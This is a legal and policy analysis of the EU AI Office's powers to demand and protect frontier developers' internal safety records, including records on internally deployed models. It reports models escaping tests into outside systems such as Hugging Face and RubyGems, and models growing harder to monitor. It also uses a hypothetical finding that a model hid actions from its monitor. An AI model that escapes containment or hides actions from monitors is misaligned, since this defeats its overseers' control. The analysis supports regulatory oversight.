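| Advice from an independent EU lawyer | Falls | *AM&S* |
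| Advice from an outside American firm | Probably stands | *AM&S*, though a company might well contest it |
| Staff messages in the meeting papers | Stands | Sensitive personal details need separate handling |

In a more careful request, the Commission would name the committee and also ask for its minutes and its recommendation to the leadership. It would exclude privileged advice but ask for a list of the documents withheld as privileged, so that it could dispute doubtful claims. If the model had not been released, the company could also argue that the Act did not yet apply to it.

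### Article 94 and the routes to court

Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance (checks on products on sale). An authority must state the exact grounds for any "measure, decision or order", communicate it without delay, and tell the company what remedies it has and the deadlines for using them. The authority must also give the company at least ten working days to comment beforehand, unless the matter is too urgent.

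It is unclear whether an information request counts as such a measure. If it does, the Commission would have to announce its demand for the committee's file at least ten working days in advance, and the company's chat system could delete old messages in the meantime. The Commission could reply that it is only gathering evidence and that the company can object in its answer. That reading is more practical, but the wording is broad enough to give companies a reasonable argument against it. Companies have a stronger claim to the information about remedies. The merger rules expressly require it in a binding request, although Article 91 does not mention it.

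The July 2026 regulation adds rights, including access to the file, once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. A company that contests a request before then cannot see the evidence that prompted it. The regulation contains no rules on privilege or self-incrimination. In competition cases, a company can take disputes about either to a hearing officer, who is independent of the investigating team. The AI Act has no such official, so a dispute between a developer and the AI Office over a lawyer's memo would have to go to court.

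#### Negotiation and annulment

Meta gained more by negotiating than by litigating, since the negotiations removed 55 of the 58 employees from the search before the case began. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks companies do best when they contest particular search terms, people or dates, which the Commission is often willing to adjust.

If talks fail, a company can bring an action under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, asking the General Court to annul the request. It has two months, plus ten days for distance, so the deadline for challenging the letters of 24 August passed in early November. The company must first show that the request is binding, which is in some doubt for those letters because they are titled "simple request".

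An Article 91 request should qualify despite that title, because courts look mainly at what an act does, and ignoring the request can lead to a fine. *Challenging European Data Protection Board decisions* (Healy and Hunt, 2026) describes a February 2026 ruling in which the Court of Justice let WhatsApp challenge a binding decision of the EU's data protection board. That decision settled a dispute between national regulators, so the ruling helps a developer only by showing that a binding act can be challenged even before the final penalty. A developer could instead refuse to answer and contest any fine afterwards.

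#### Suspension while the court decides

A legal challenge does not suspend the request, so a company that wants to withhold its documents needs an interim order. In Lagardère's case, the General Court suspended the demand in November 2023 but told the company to keep collecting and preserving the documents. It lifted the suspension in January 2024, and Lagardère handed over part of the material on 30 January. A week later the Court of Justice suspended the demand for private phones and accounts. In June 2024 the General Court suspended the demand for everything Lagardère had not yet supplied, apparently until the final judgment two years later.

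A similar delay would matter a great deal in AI, because a developer may have replaced the model before the judges rule on the documents about the decision to release it. The developer would also be under less pressure to comply in the meantime. The Commission threatened Lagardère with up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, while the AI Act appears to allow no daily penalties. But a lawsuit could help the Commission if the courts order the developer to preserve its documents, as they ordered Lagardère to do. The AI Office cannot order this itself.

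A company is unlikely to win a suspension just because the Commission did not ask informally first. Even in merger cases, the Commission may go straight to a formal decision if it fears that documents will disappear or wants to use the threat of sanctions to ensure a complete answer, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU General Court Confirms Antitrust Information Gathering Powers*.

### When foreign law forbids disclosure

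Most leading developers are American, and some of their documents may be subject to US secrecy law. If a developer and a US agency jointly tested a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, the results might be classified, and giving them to a foreign official without permission could be a crime. Export controls can also require a company to get a licence before showing certain technical data to foreigners. The Code of Practice lets signatories redact a Model Report where national security law requires it, but Article 91 has no such exception.

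The EU courts have been unsympathetic to arguments of this kind. Lagardère argued that French criminal law prohibited it from passing on employees' private messages. The General Court answered that EU law takes precedence over the law of a member state, and that the French code also exempts acts authorised by legislation. The point about precedence cannot settle a conflict with American law, because EU law does not take precedence over American law.

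A US developer would more likely have to argue that it cannot comply. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a decision is invalid on this ground only if the duty was objectively and absolutely impossible to perform from the moment the Commission imposed it. A criminal penalty abroad might not make disclosure impossible in that sense. The closest precedent is *Nuctech* (T-284/24 R), in which a Chinese maker of security scanners claimed that producing documents would violate Chinese law. The court rejected the claim at the interim stage because the company had not substantiated it.

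Under *Nuctech*, a developer with better proof might still be able to resist disclosure. It would need to identify the statute and the pages concerned, and preferably show that it had asked the US authorities for permission and been refused. Even then, the argument would cover only those pages. A classified annex on nuclear tests would not entitle the developer to withhold the committee's cyber results or its discussion of whether to delay the release.

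OpenAI might also argue that its provider in the EU, an Irish subsidiary, cannot produce the Safety Advisory Group's papers, which are presumably in California. Vivendi similarly argued that it could not produce documents held by the Bolloré Group, which controls it. It then produced them during the case, and the judges concluded that compliance had been possible. An Irish subsidiary whose board oversees systemic risk would have trouble arguing that it cannot get the file its parent used to judge that risk.

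The US government does not appear to have taken a public position on whether American developers may give the AI Office their internal safety records, but it has objected to EU digital regulation more generally. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules aimed at American technology companies. That August, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned large technology companies that they might break US law if they weakened Americans' privacy or data security to satisfy a foreign government. His examples included the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, but not the AI Act.

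Neither statement prohibits a developer from answering an Article 91 request, and a general warning is unlikely to satisfy the court, which wanted proof in *Nuctech*. The warning about privacy could still affect what companies send. Test results contain little about ordinary Americans, but monitoring logs from a released model may include their conversations. A developer would have good reason to remove identifying details from those logs before sending them to Brussels.

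## Models that are used or tested inside a company before release

A developer could also refuse a demand for internal documents by arguing that the AI Act does not apply to a model that isn't on the market yet. This objection would cover some of a company's most serious decisions, such as whether to continue training a model or let employees use it.

Axios, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026), reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A Model Report is due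 only when a model goes on the market, so the AI Office might never get one for a model kept internal, and could know least about the most dangerous models.

### What the Act excludes

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) has a similar exception for models used in research, development or prototyping before that point. A company can therefore argue both that its work is exempt and that the model is not yet a general-purpose AI model.

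But Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the test for systemic risk. Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that companies plan their computing in advance and so can know before training ends that a model will meet the test. The duty to notify would make little sense if the Act never applied before release. A company could still argue that the duty covers only models intended for the market, so it need not notify the Commission of a model it plans to keep for itself.

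The Code of Practice also applies before release, because Measure 1.2 has signatories assess and reduce systemic risks over the model's whole lifecycle. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that this includes new evaluations when a model's training compute, inference compute or access to tools passes certain thresholds. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's statement that providers' duties under the Act also run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. The Code cannot settle whether the Act covers models before release, because it is voluntary and applies only to models that the Act already covers.

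The two sets of provisions are easiest to reconcile for a model that has since been released. Under Recital 97, the exception for research does not affect the duty to comply once a model is on the market. A provider that had to assess risks during development should be able to show that it did so, and the Commission can ask for the old test results and memos. On this reading, Article 2(8) mostly delays the Commission's access, though the Commission might never get access if the provider never releases the model.

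### When internal use may count as release

Kwon and Casper point out that a model employees use for work before release often has fewer safeguards than the version customers get. Employees may use "helpful-only" versions, which are built to comply with any request, and may let these models change experimental code or start training runs.

Kwon and Casper think the Act covers most use of models inside a company before release. They start from Article 3(11), under which a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system "for own use". The exclusion for research and testing covers only what happens before that. Article 3(11) applies to systems rather than models, but under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Connecting a model to tools, files and infrastructure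 creates a system, and internal use normally involves doing this. Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, but they think a company that uses AI to speed up the development of commercial models cannot rely on this exemption.

This argument is weaker for systems used only outside the EU, because Article 3(11) refers to own use "in the Union". It may not cover a system that only employees in San Francisco can open, but the same system might be covered once a colleague in Dublin logs in. It would be odd for a safety regulator's access to the test results to depend on where employees log in.

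Recital 97 also says that the duties for models should not apply to models used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A company would rely on the first statement and the Commission on the second. Neither could be sure of winning, because recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties that its articles do not contain.

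The Commission's July 2025 guidelines support broad coverage. Under them, a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. A model that writes most of the code behind a public product seems essential to that product.

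The guidelines also treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, whether the work happens before or after release. If a company makes an internal version by further training the base of a released model, the Commission can argue that the model is already on the market even though no customer can use that version. This argument could cover many internal models, but not one from a new pre-training run, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

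These readings lead to different results depending on how the company uses the model.

| Unreleased model | Whether the duties apply | What the AI Office gets unasked |
|---|---|---|
| New model in training, with release planned | Notification does; the rest is disputed before release | Notification and the Framework |
| Internal version built from a released model's base | Probably, under the Commission's guidelines | An updated Model Report if the company thinks the change undermines the old one |
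| New model that staff use for work essential to a public product | Probably, under the guidelines, if the use has a link to the EU | A Model Report, if the company accepts that the model counts as on the market |
| Research model that the company never plans to release | Most doubtful | Possibly nothing, unless there is a serious incident |

### The dispute over escapes during testing

Lawyers and officials have disagreed about the exclusion since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests. Bot Mutiny quotes comments that both sides made to Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

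An anonymous Commission official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates globally, and the incident affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

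The official's position is narrower than the one the Commission gave Soares. If the duties begin with pre-training, the Commission can ask how a company assessed the risk of escape before one happens. If they become enforceable only after harm outside the company, the Office could not act on a model that repeatedly tried to escape and failed, even though those attempts would be the best warning it could get.

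It is also hard to find a basis in the Act for the official's test. Article 2(1) covers some companies outside the EU because people use their AI's output in the EU, but that provision concerns systems, not models. Under Article 2(8), testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to enter Hugging Face. The lifecycle argument has more support in the text, at least for a model that the company has released or plans to release.

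Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Gori describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. Gori asks whether a developer should be able to make the same argument about an AI model that escapes, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent the escape. That examination would require the developer's internal records.

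The OpenAI case could depend on which model the Commission builds it around. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume models they keep in-house are outside the Act's scope. But Scannell's argument is strongest for this kind of model. If a released model also took part, the Commission could avoid much of the problem by building its case on how OpenAI had assessed that model.

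#### Incident reports and further questions

The Commission already seems to treat some test incidents as reportable. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. That report could hardly have been required if Article 2(8) exempted everything that happens during a test. The Commission also says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

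*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the incident. A regulator that depends on incident reports will therefore learn about some escapes but may miss others.

The Commission has asked about testing before any court has settled the law. According to Constantin, Virkkunen said in October that its first requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically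 harder to monitor. A company can answer such questions and still maintain that the Act did not require it to.

If a company did refuse, the Commission would have less leverage over an unreleased model. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the Office can ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". A recall does little about a model that only employees can use. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a provider can also say it has shut a model down and moved to another. Pandit suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

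### Knowing which model to ask about

Even if the law covers an internal model, the AI Office may not know that the model exists. When a company releases a model, customers, researchers and journalists soon find out what it can do. Kwon and Casper argue that models used only internally get no such outside scrutiny, so regulators learn only what the company chooses to tell them. For these models, they say, European regulators mainly get the high-level Framework, which need not include any model's test results. Regulators may also get incident reports, but only after something has gone wrong.

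A power to demand documents does not solve this problem, because the regulator must already know what to request and from whom. Kwon and Casper describe a circle in which regulators need information about a model to show that they have authority over it, but need that authority to get the information.

Internal models also change without a clear moment of release. A company might test a model in January, train it on company code in February and connect it to other agents in March. The Code leaves the provider to judge when changes call for an update, so staff could consider each change minor and never redo the assessment, even if the model had become much more capable.

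Kwon and Casper published this analysis in January 2026, before the Commission could compel anyone to answer. Their point about the Framework still holds, but the Office now has some ways to find out about models it doesn't already know of. Through the duty to notify, it should learn of new models whose training exceeds the compute threshold, at least those that the company plans to release. Where a company has published its procedures, as OpenAI has, the Office could also ask for a list of every model that has passed the safety review for internal use since August 2026, without needing to know any of their names.

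The Office could also justify such a request by pointing to models already on the market. If an internal model has reached the next risk tier, the forecast in the company's Framework is out of date, and the Office needs the test results to check this. This argument applies whether or not the internal model is on the market. But it supports access only to information that bears on the Framework or a released model, so a developer could resist a request for everything its staff know about an internal one.

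Checking the replies is a separate problem. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, warned in an open letter summarised by Uuk that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and evaluation results. Records of computing use would be especially useful here, because a large training run missing from the notifications would suggest a model the Office has not heard about.

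### Reports from employees

An employee could tell the AI Office which model to ask about. The Office's reporting tool, open since November 2025, lets people do this anonymously through an encrypted channel, and officials can send follow-up questions without learning who sent the report.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report violations of EU law that they learn about through their work. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report violations of the Act. The Directive covers current and former employees, contractors and job applicants. They may report to a public authority, including an EU body, without first complaining inside the company.

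An employer may not dismiss or otherwise punish someone for such a report. If a dismissal is disputed in court, the employer must prove that it had other, justified grounds. Someone who reports is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the violation. The same protection can cover the disclosure of business secrets. The directive does not override the protection of classified information or legal privilege.

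The dispute over Article 2(8) affects this protection too. If the Act exempts internal testing, an employee who reports a reckless test may not be reporting a violation. But the directive requires only that the person had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and within its scope. Since the Commission says that the duties begin with pre-training, an employee could reasonably believe that they apply to a model in testing.

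Location is a bigger obstacle, because the directive works through the national laws of EU member states. A researcher at OpenAI's Irish subsidiary could rely on Irish law, but one employed in California probably could not. California's law on frontier AI protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not name foreign regulators, so employees in California may have less protection than their EU colleagues if they inform the AI Office, even though they may be best placed to do so.

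#### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows why employees might hesitate even when everyone accepts that their work involves some contact with outsiders. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

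The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, the outside evaluator that had tested OpenAI's models, was part of the job. Korbak also reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

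Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher's job can include talking to an evaluator even when company rules limit what the researcher may share. To judge between them, an outsider would need to see the messages to METR and the rules that applied at the time.

The Whistleblower Directive might not have helped the three even if they had worked in the EU. METR is a private organisation, so an ordinary conversation with it is not a report to a public authority. The directive also protects people who go public, but usually only if an authority has failed to act, the danger is urgent, or a report to an authority would risk retaliation or have little chance of success. An employee in the EU who wanted protection would have a better chance of it by sending the same information to the AI Office.

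## What protects the information once the Commission holds it

Suppose a developer's staff write a four-page memo about a new model. The first two pages describe a method for training the model to work alone for several days, including the settings that made the method succeed. The other two report that in some tests the model hid actions from its monitor, and that staff do not yet know why. The AI Office obtains the memo through an Article 91 request. A rival would want the training method, and an attacker or a journalist would want the test results.

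Margoni and King (2026) explain in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* that the Act limits sensitive information to narrower audiences, who must keep it confidential. The memo would go only to the authorities, but they include many more people than the officials who asked for it.

### Officials, appointed experts and the scientific panel

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including business secrets and source code. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

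Article 78(2) limits requests to data that is "strictly necessary", while Article 91 requires only that additional information be "necessary". A developer can use the stricter wording to argue that a request is too broad before it hands anything over. For example, the AI Office clearly needs a safety finding to judge the company's risk assessment, but it may not need the exact training settings.

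The duty to delete offers less protection than it seems. The Commission can have up to ten years, plus any time in court, to impose a fine, and it could plausibly say it needs the memo throughout.

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also binds EU officials personally to professional secrecy, even after they leave their posts. In the 2006 case *Bank Austria Creditanstalt* (T-198/03), the General Court set three conditions for this protection: only a limited number of people know the information, disclosing it could cause serious harm, and the interest in secrecy is objectively worthy of protection. The court added that a company's interest in hiding the details of its own infringement deserves no particular protection.

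The training method easily meets these conditions. The safety finding meets them as long as publishing it would help someone fool the monitor. Once the developer has fixed the problem, its only remaining reason for secrecy may be that the finding proves a breach of the Act, which would probably not be enough.

Article 78 also has an exception for the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets. These include exercising freedom of expression and revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. An official who gave the safety finding to a newspaper might rely on this exception, but would still be accountable for breaking Article 339 and the staff rules.

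Experts whom the Commission appoints to test the model might need the memo to design their tests. Articles 78 and 339 bind them too, but the Commission's July 2026 regulation sets no minimum standard for their security arrangements. Their duty of secrecy continues after their appointment ends, but their commitment to maintain these arrangements does not, so that commitment would not cover a copy an expert forgot to delete.

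Normally only three members of the scientific panel would see the memo, but the whole panel votes on whether to issue a qualified alert. To persuade the other members that the monitor is unreliable, those three would have to describe at least part of the finding to them.

### National and foreign authorities

Under Article 75(3) of the Act, a national authority investigating a high-risk product, such as software for screening job applicants, can also ask the AI Office for information about the model inside if it cannot get that information itself. The Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This route will matter little for now, because under the 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex, the main rules for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 or, for some products, August 2028.

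The national authority must keep the memo confidential under Article 78, but its computer security may be worse than the Commission's. Before anyone discloses information that authorities have exchanged in confidence, they must consult the national authority that supplied it, but they need not consult the developer that wrote it.

If the memo mentioned an agreement with a rival, a national competition authority might also take an interest in it. The closest precedent is *Spanish Banks* (C-67/91), a 1992 Court of Justice ruling on information the Commission had gathered under competition law. The Court held that national authorities could not use the information as evidence for other purposes, but could consider it when deciding whether to open their own case. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, secrecy would not protect the developer from a second investigation.

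Article 78 also allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary, comply with relevant international and trade agreements, and be covered by an arrangement that guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality. The article does not require the Commission to tell the developer or ask for its consent, so a British or American agency could receive the memo without the developer's knowledge.

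### Another company defending itself

Access to the file is the most direct legal route by which one developer's information can reach another. Suppose the Commission accuses a second developer of ignoring the danger that models may hide actions from their monitors. The Commission adds the first developer's memo to the file to help show that other companies knew of this danger. The second developer has a right to see the evidence against it.

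Articles 8 and 9 of the European Commission's July 2026 regulation set out the procedure. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the accused company receives every document mentioned in them, with business secrets redacted. The company's own staff would probably see the safety finding in some form, with the training method redacted.

A small group of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the whole file without redactions. They must not be employees of the accused company. They may use what they read only for that case and related proceedings, and must not pass it on to anyone who has not signed the same terms. The Commission chooses the technical means and duration of access, and can require them to read some documents at its own premises.

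The advisers have one week to ask the Commission to show their client a redacted version of another document, or to admit more advisers. The Commission may agree only in exceptional cases, where doing so is indispensable to the company's right to be heard.

#### When harm outweighs the right of defence

The developer that supplied the memo can try to keep the training method even from these advisers. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may withhold or redact a document if the likely harm to the supplier outweighs the document's importance for the defence. The developer would have a good case here, because the accused company needs to know what the memo reveals about monitoring but can probably defend itself without knowing how to train the model.

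If the Commission finds that a passage is not confidential, or that there is an overriding interest in disclosing it, it must tell the developer, which has one week to object. If the developer objects, the Commission can still adopt a reasoned decision to disclose the passage. That decision takes effect no sooner than a week after the Commission notifies the developer of it.

That second week gives the developer time to ask the General Court for an interim order. The Court of Justice required such an opportunity in *AKZO Chemie* (53/85), a 1986 case in which the Commission had given a chemicals company's documents to a complainant before the company could go to court. A week is still very little time to prepare an application that must explain, page by page, why disclosure would cause serious and irreparable harm.

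Developers can also lose protection if they do not properly support their confidentiality claims. The Commission may require a developer to mark the secrets in each document, justify each claim, provide a redacted version and briefly describe what it has removed. If the developer does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential, even if every page is marked "secret".

#### Documents supplied voluntarily

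Anyone who supplies documents voluntarily is taken to agree that the Commission may give access to them under Article 8. Replies to the "simple" requests of August 2026 that Mätzler describes probably do not count as voluntary, because the Commission can fine a company for failing to answer. Documents that a company hands over during an informal dialogue probably do count as voluntary, so a developer might prefer a formal request for its most sensitive documents.

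The confidentiality rules in Article 9 leave another gap because they cover documents obtained "for the purposes of proceedings opened", and the Commission requested documents from OpenAI and Anthropic before opening any case. Article 78 still protects those documents. The Commission could remove the doubt by also applying the one-week notice to anything it later adds to a case file.

#### What advisers may do afterwards

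These rules are probably weakest on outside technical experts. If an expert takes a job with the accused company or another company in the same markets, during the investigation or in the three years after it, the expert and the accused company must tell the Commission. The expert must also give an assurance that they no longer have access to the documents. The regulation does not prohibit taking the job, and a short consulting contract might not count as employment.

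Even so, these advisers face a stricter reporting duty than the experts the Commission appoints. The regulation does not require Commission experts to report jobs they start after their appointment ends, although they may have had access to the model as well as the memo.

#### The draft rules for AI systems

The Commission is preparing similar rules for products such as chatbots. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the Commission published a draft on 12 October, took comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year. As with models, only outside advisers would get access to the file.

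The underlying law differs in two ways. The amendment on EUR-Lex provides for "negotiated disclosure", in which the parties first try to agree on terms and the AI Office decides if they cannot. It also requires the Office to give national authorities the information it obtains when outside experts or auditors help it monitor compliance. If such experts found the memo while examining a chatbot, more authorities could receive it than in a case about the model.

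The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the safeguards but recommends stronger protection for third parties who supply information. Uuk had made a similar point about models in April, arguing that complainants' identities should be confidential by default because a business that builds on a model and complains about its developer could face higher prices or lose access. The final regulation for models protects "other confidential information" but does not mention complainants' identities.

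### A journalist's request

Under Regulation 1049/2001, any EU citizen or resident can request, without giving a reason, a document that an EU institution holds, including one it received from a company. A rival with a registered office in the EU has the same right. The regulation covers the memo as soon as the Commission has a copy.

The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine public security, regardless of any public interest in disclosure. If only part of the document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest. It normally consults the company before deciding, but the company cannot veto disclosure.

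In several fields the courts let the Commission presume that a whole investigation file is confidential, without examining each document. The Court of Justice accepted this for state aid in *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (C-139/07 P, 2010), for mergers in *Odile Jacob* (C-404/10 P, 2012) and for cartels in *EnBW* (C-365/12 P, 2014). It reasoned that companies under investigation have only limited access to these files, and that those limits would be pointless if any member of the public could see more.

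In the third case, the energy company EnBW wanted the Commission's file on a cartel in electrical equipment so it could claim damages. The Court did not accept a general wish to claim damages as an overriding public interest. EnBW would have had to show that it needed particular documents for its claim.

No court appears to have decided whether the same presumption applies to files under the AI Act. The argument for applying it is strong because the rules on access to the file are at least as strict as those in competition law. The argument is weaker before the Commission opens a case, when there may be no investigation file in the same sense.

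The general presumption of confidentiality fits least well for documents that companies submit routinely. In *PTC Therapeutics* (C-175/18 P, 2020), a drug company tried to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing a clinical study report that it had submitted to get its product approved. The Court held that no general presumption protected the report. The company had to explain how releasing specific passages would harm it, and it had not done so. A Model Report is more like that study report than a cartel file, so the developer might have to defend it passage by passage.

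A journalist seeking the memo would do best to request only the safety finding and argue that there is an overriding public interest in disclosure of an unsolved danger. The Commission could reply that publication would teach people how to evade the monitor. This would persuade a court while the weakness exists, but much less after the developer has fixed it. The training method would probably stay secret even then, though it would become harder to protect with age. The Court of Justice held in *Baumeister* (C-15/16, 2018) that business information at least five years old is normally no longer secret unless the company shows that it still matters commercially.

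### What a company can claim after a leak

Under Article 340 of the Treaty, the EU must compensate for damage that its institutions or staff cause in the course of their duties. The claimant must prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects it and actual loss caused directly by the breach. It normally has five years to sue.

The best-known case about a failure to protect a source is *Adams v Commission* (145/83). In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, told the Commission about its anti-competitive vitamin contracts, sent internal documents and asked the Commission not to reveal his name. The Commission later gave Roche edited copies of some of the documents, which Roche used to identify him. Roche's lawyer told the Commission that the company might bring criminal charges, but the Commission did not warn Adams. The Swiss authorities arrested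 him when he entered the country at the end of 1974, and a court convicted him of economic espionage.

In 1985 the Court of Justice held that the Commission had breached its duty of confidentiality to Stanley Adams. That duty also covered information supplied voluntarily, if the supplier asked for confidentiality and the Commission accepted the information on those terms. But the Court halved the Commission's liability because Adams had also been careless. He had not told the Commission that the documents could identify him, had not asked how it would use them, and had returned to Switzerland without checking whether it was safe.

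The reduction in Adams suggests that a developer may have to bear part of the loss if it sends the memo without warning the Commission that an innocent-looking number reveals the training method, and the Commission then leaves that number in a redacted copy. Adams also shows that redaction can fail when the reader already knows the business well, as a rival AI developer would.

Proving where a leak came from is often harder than proving that secrecy was required. *Kočner v Europol* (C-755/21 P, 2024) concerned private messages that reached the press after Slovak authorities seized a phone. The claimant could not show whether Europol, the EU police agency, or the Slovak authorities had leaked them. The Court of Justice still awarded €2,000, because the law governing Europol makes the agency and the member state jointly liable. The AI Act has no such rule. If the Commission, a national authority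 and two outside experts all had copies of the memo, the developer might be unable to prove who leaked it.

Compensation in past cases has also been small compared with what a frontier training method may be worth. In *Franchet and Byk* (T-48/05), a 2008 case that partly concerned leaks from the Commission's anti-fraud office, two officials received €56,000 in total for non-material harm. A developer could claim lost profits instead, but would have to estimate how much sooner a rival caught up and show that the memo was the cause.

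Suing the rival may be more useful. Under the trade secrets directive, national courts can order a company to stop using a secret and pay damages if it knew or should have known that someone had disclosed the secret unlawfully. That could limit further losses in the EU, but would help little if a company outside the EU used the method or someone posted the memo online anonymously.

### How likely a leak is and what would hurt most

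The Commission's systems are at risk of intrusion. In February 2026 it announced that it had found traces of an attack on the system that manages its staff's mobile devices. The attackers may have obtained some employees' names and phone numbers. The Commission said it contained the incident within nine hours and found no compromised phones. In March it confirmed an attack on the cloud service that hosts its Europa.eu websites. The attackers apparently took data, but the Commission said its internal systems were not affected.

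Neither incident is known to have exposed AI developers' documents, so they are weak evidence about the security of the AI Office's files. The theft from the European Medicines Agency in late 2020 is a closer comparison. Attackers obtained confidential documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and published some online. The agency said that someone had altered some of the correspondence before publication in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. A thief could similarly change "sometimes hid actions" in the memo to "always hides actions". The developer might then have to publish the real text to correct the false one.

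Article 78's duty of adequate cybersecurity does not require the Commission to match the developer's protection. If the developer keeps the memo on a system that 40 employees can reach, sending a copy to an ordinary office network would increase the risk considerably. The intruder could also be an AI agent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists illegal access to government data among the year's breaches by AI agents.

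Job moves threaten the training method more than the document itself. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. There seems to be no known case of a Commission expert taking a developer's secrets to a rival, but the Commission gained its power to compel evaluations only in August, so this is little reassurance. EU staff rules require former officials to report new jobs for two years, and the Commission can forbid or restrict a job that is related to their recent work and conflicts with its interests. These rules reduce the risk, but a former official could still remember a method short enough to fit in a paragraph. OpenAI's model leaked such a method in a single GitHub post, and other contestants soon used it.

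*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) ranks four kinds of information by sensitivity. The paper is about a company's own auditors, but its ranking also helps identify which parts of an internal decision record a regulator should handle most carefully.

| Kind of information | Sensitivity | What a leak could do | Access suggested for auditors |
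|---|---|---|---|
| Structural: board minutes, policies, organisation charts | Low to medium | Mostly damage the company's reputation | The company's ordinary systems |
| Procedural: test methods, system documentation, design of controls | Medium | Help an attacker get around a safeguard | A confidentiality agreement and restricted handling |
| Operational: interviews, incident records, internal messages | Medium to high | Reveal weaknesses and how staff bypass the rules | Controlled access and supervised review of messages |
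| Technical: weights, logs, training procedures, test results | High | Let someone copy or misuse the model | A sealed environment, time limits and monitoring |

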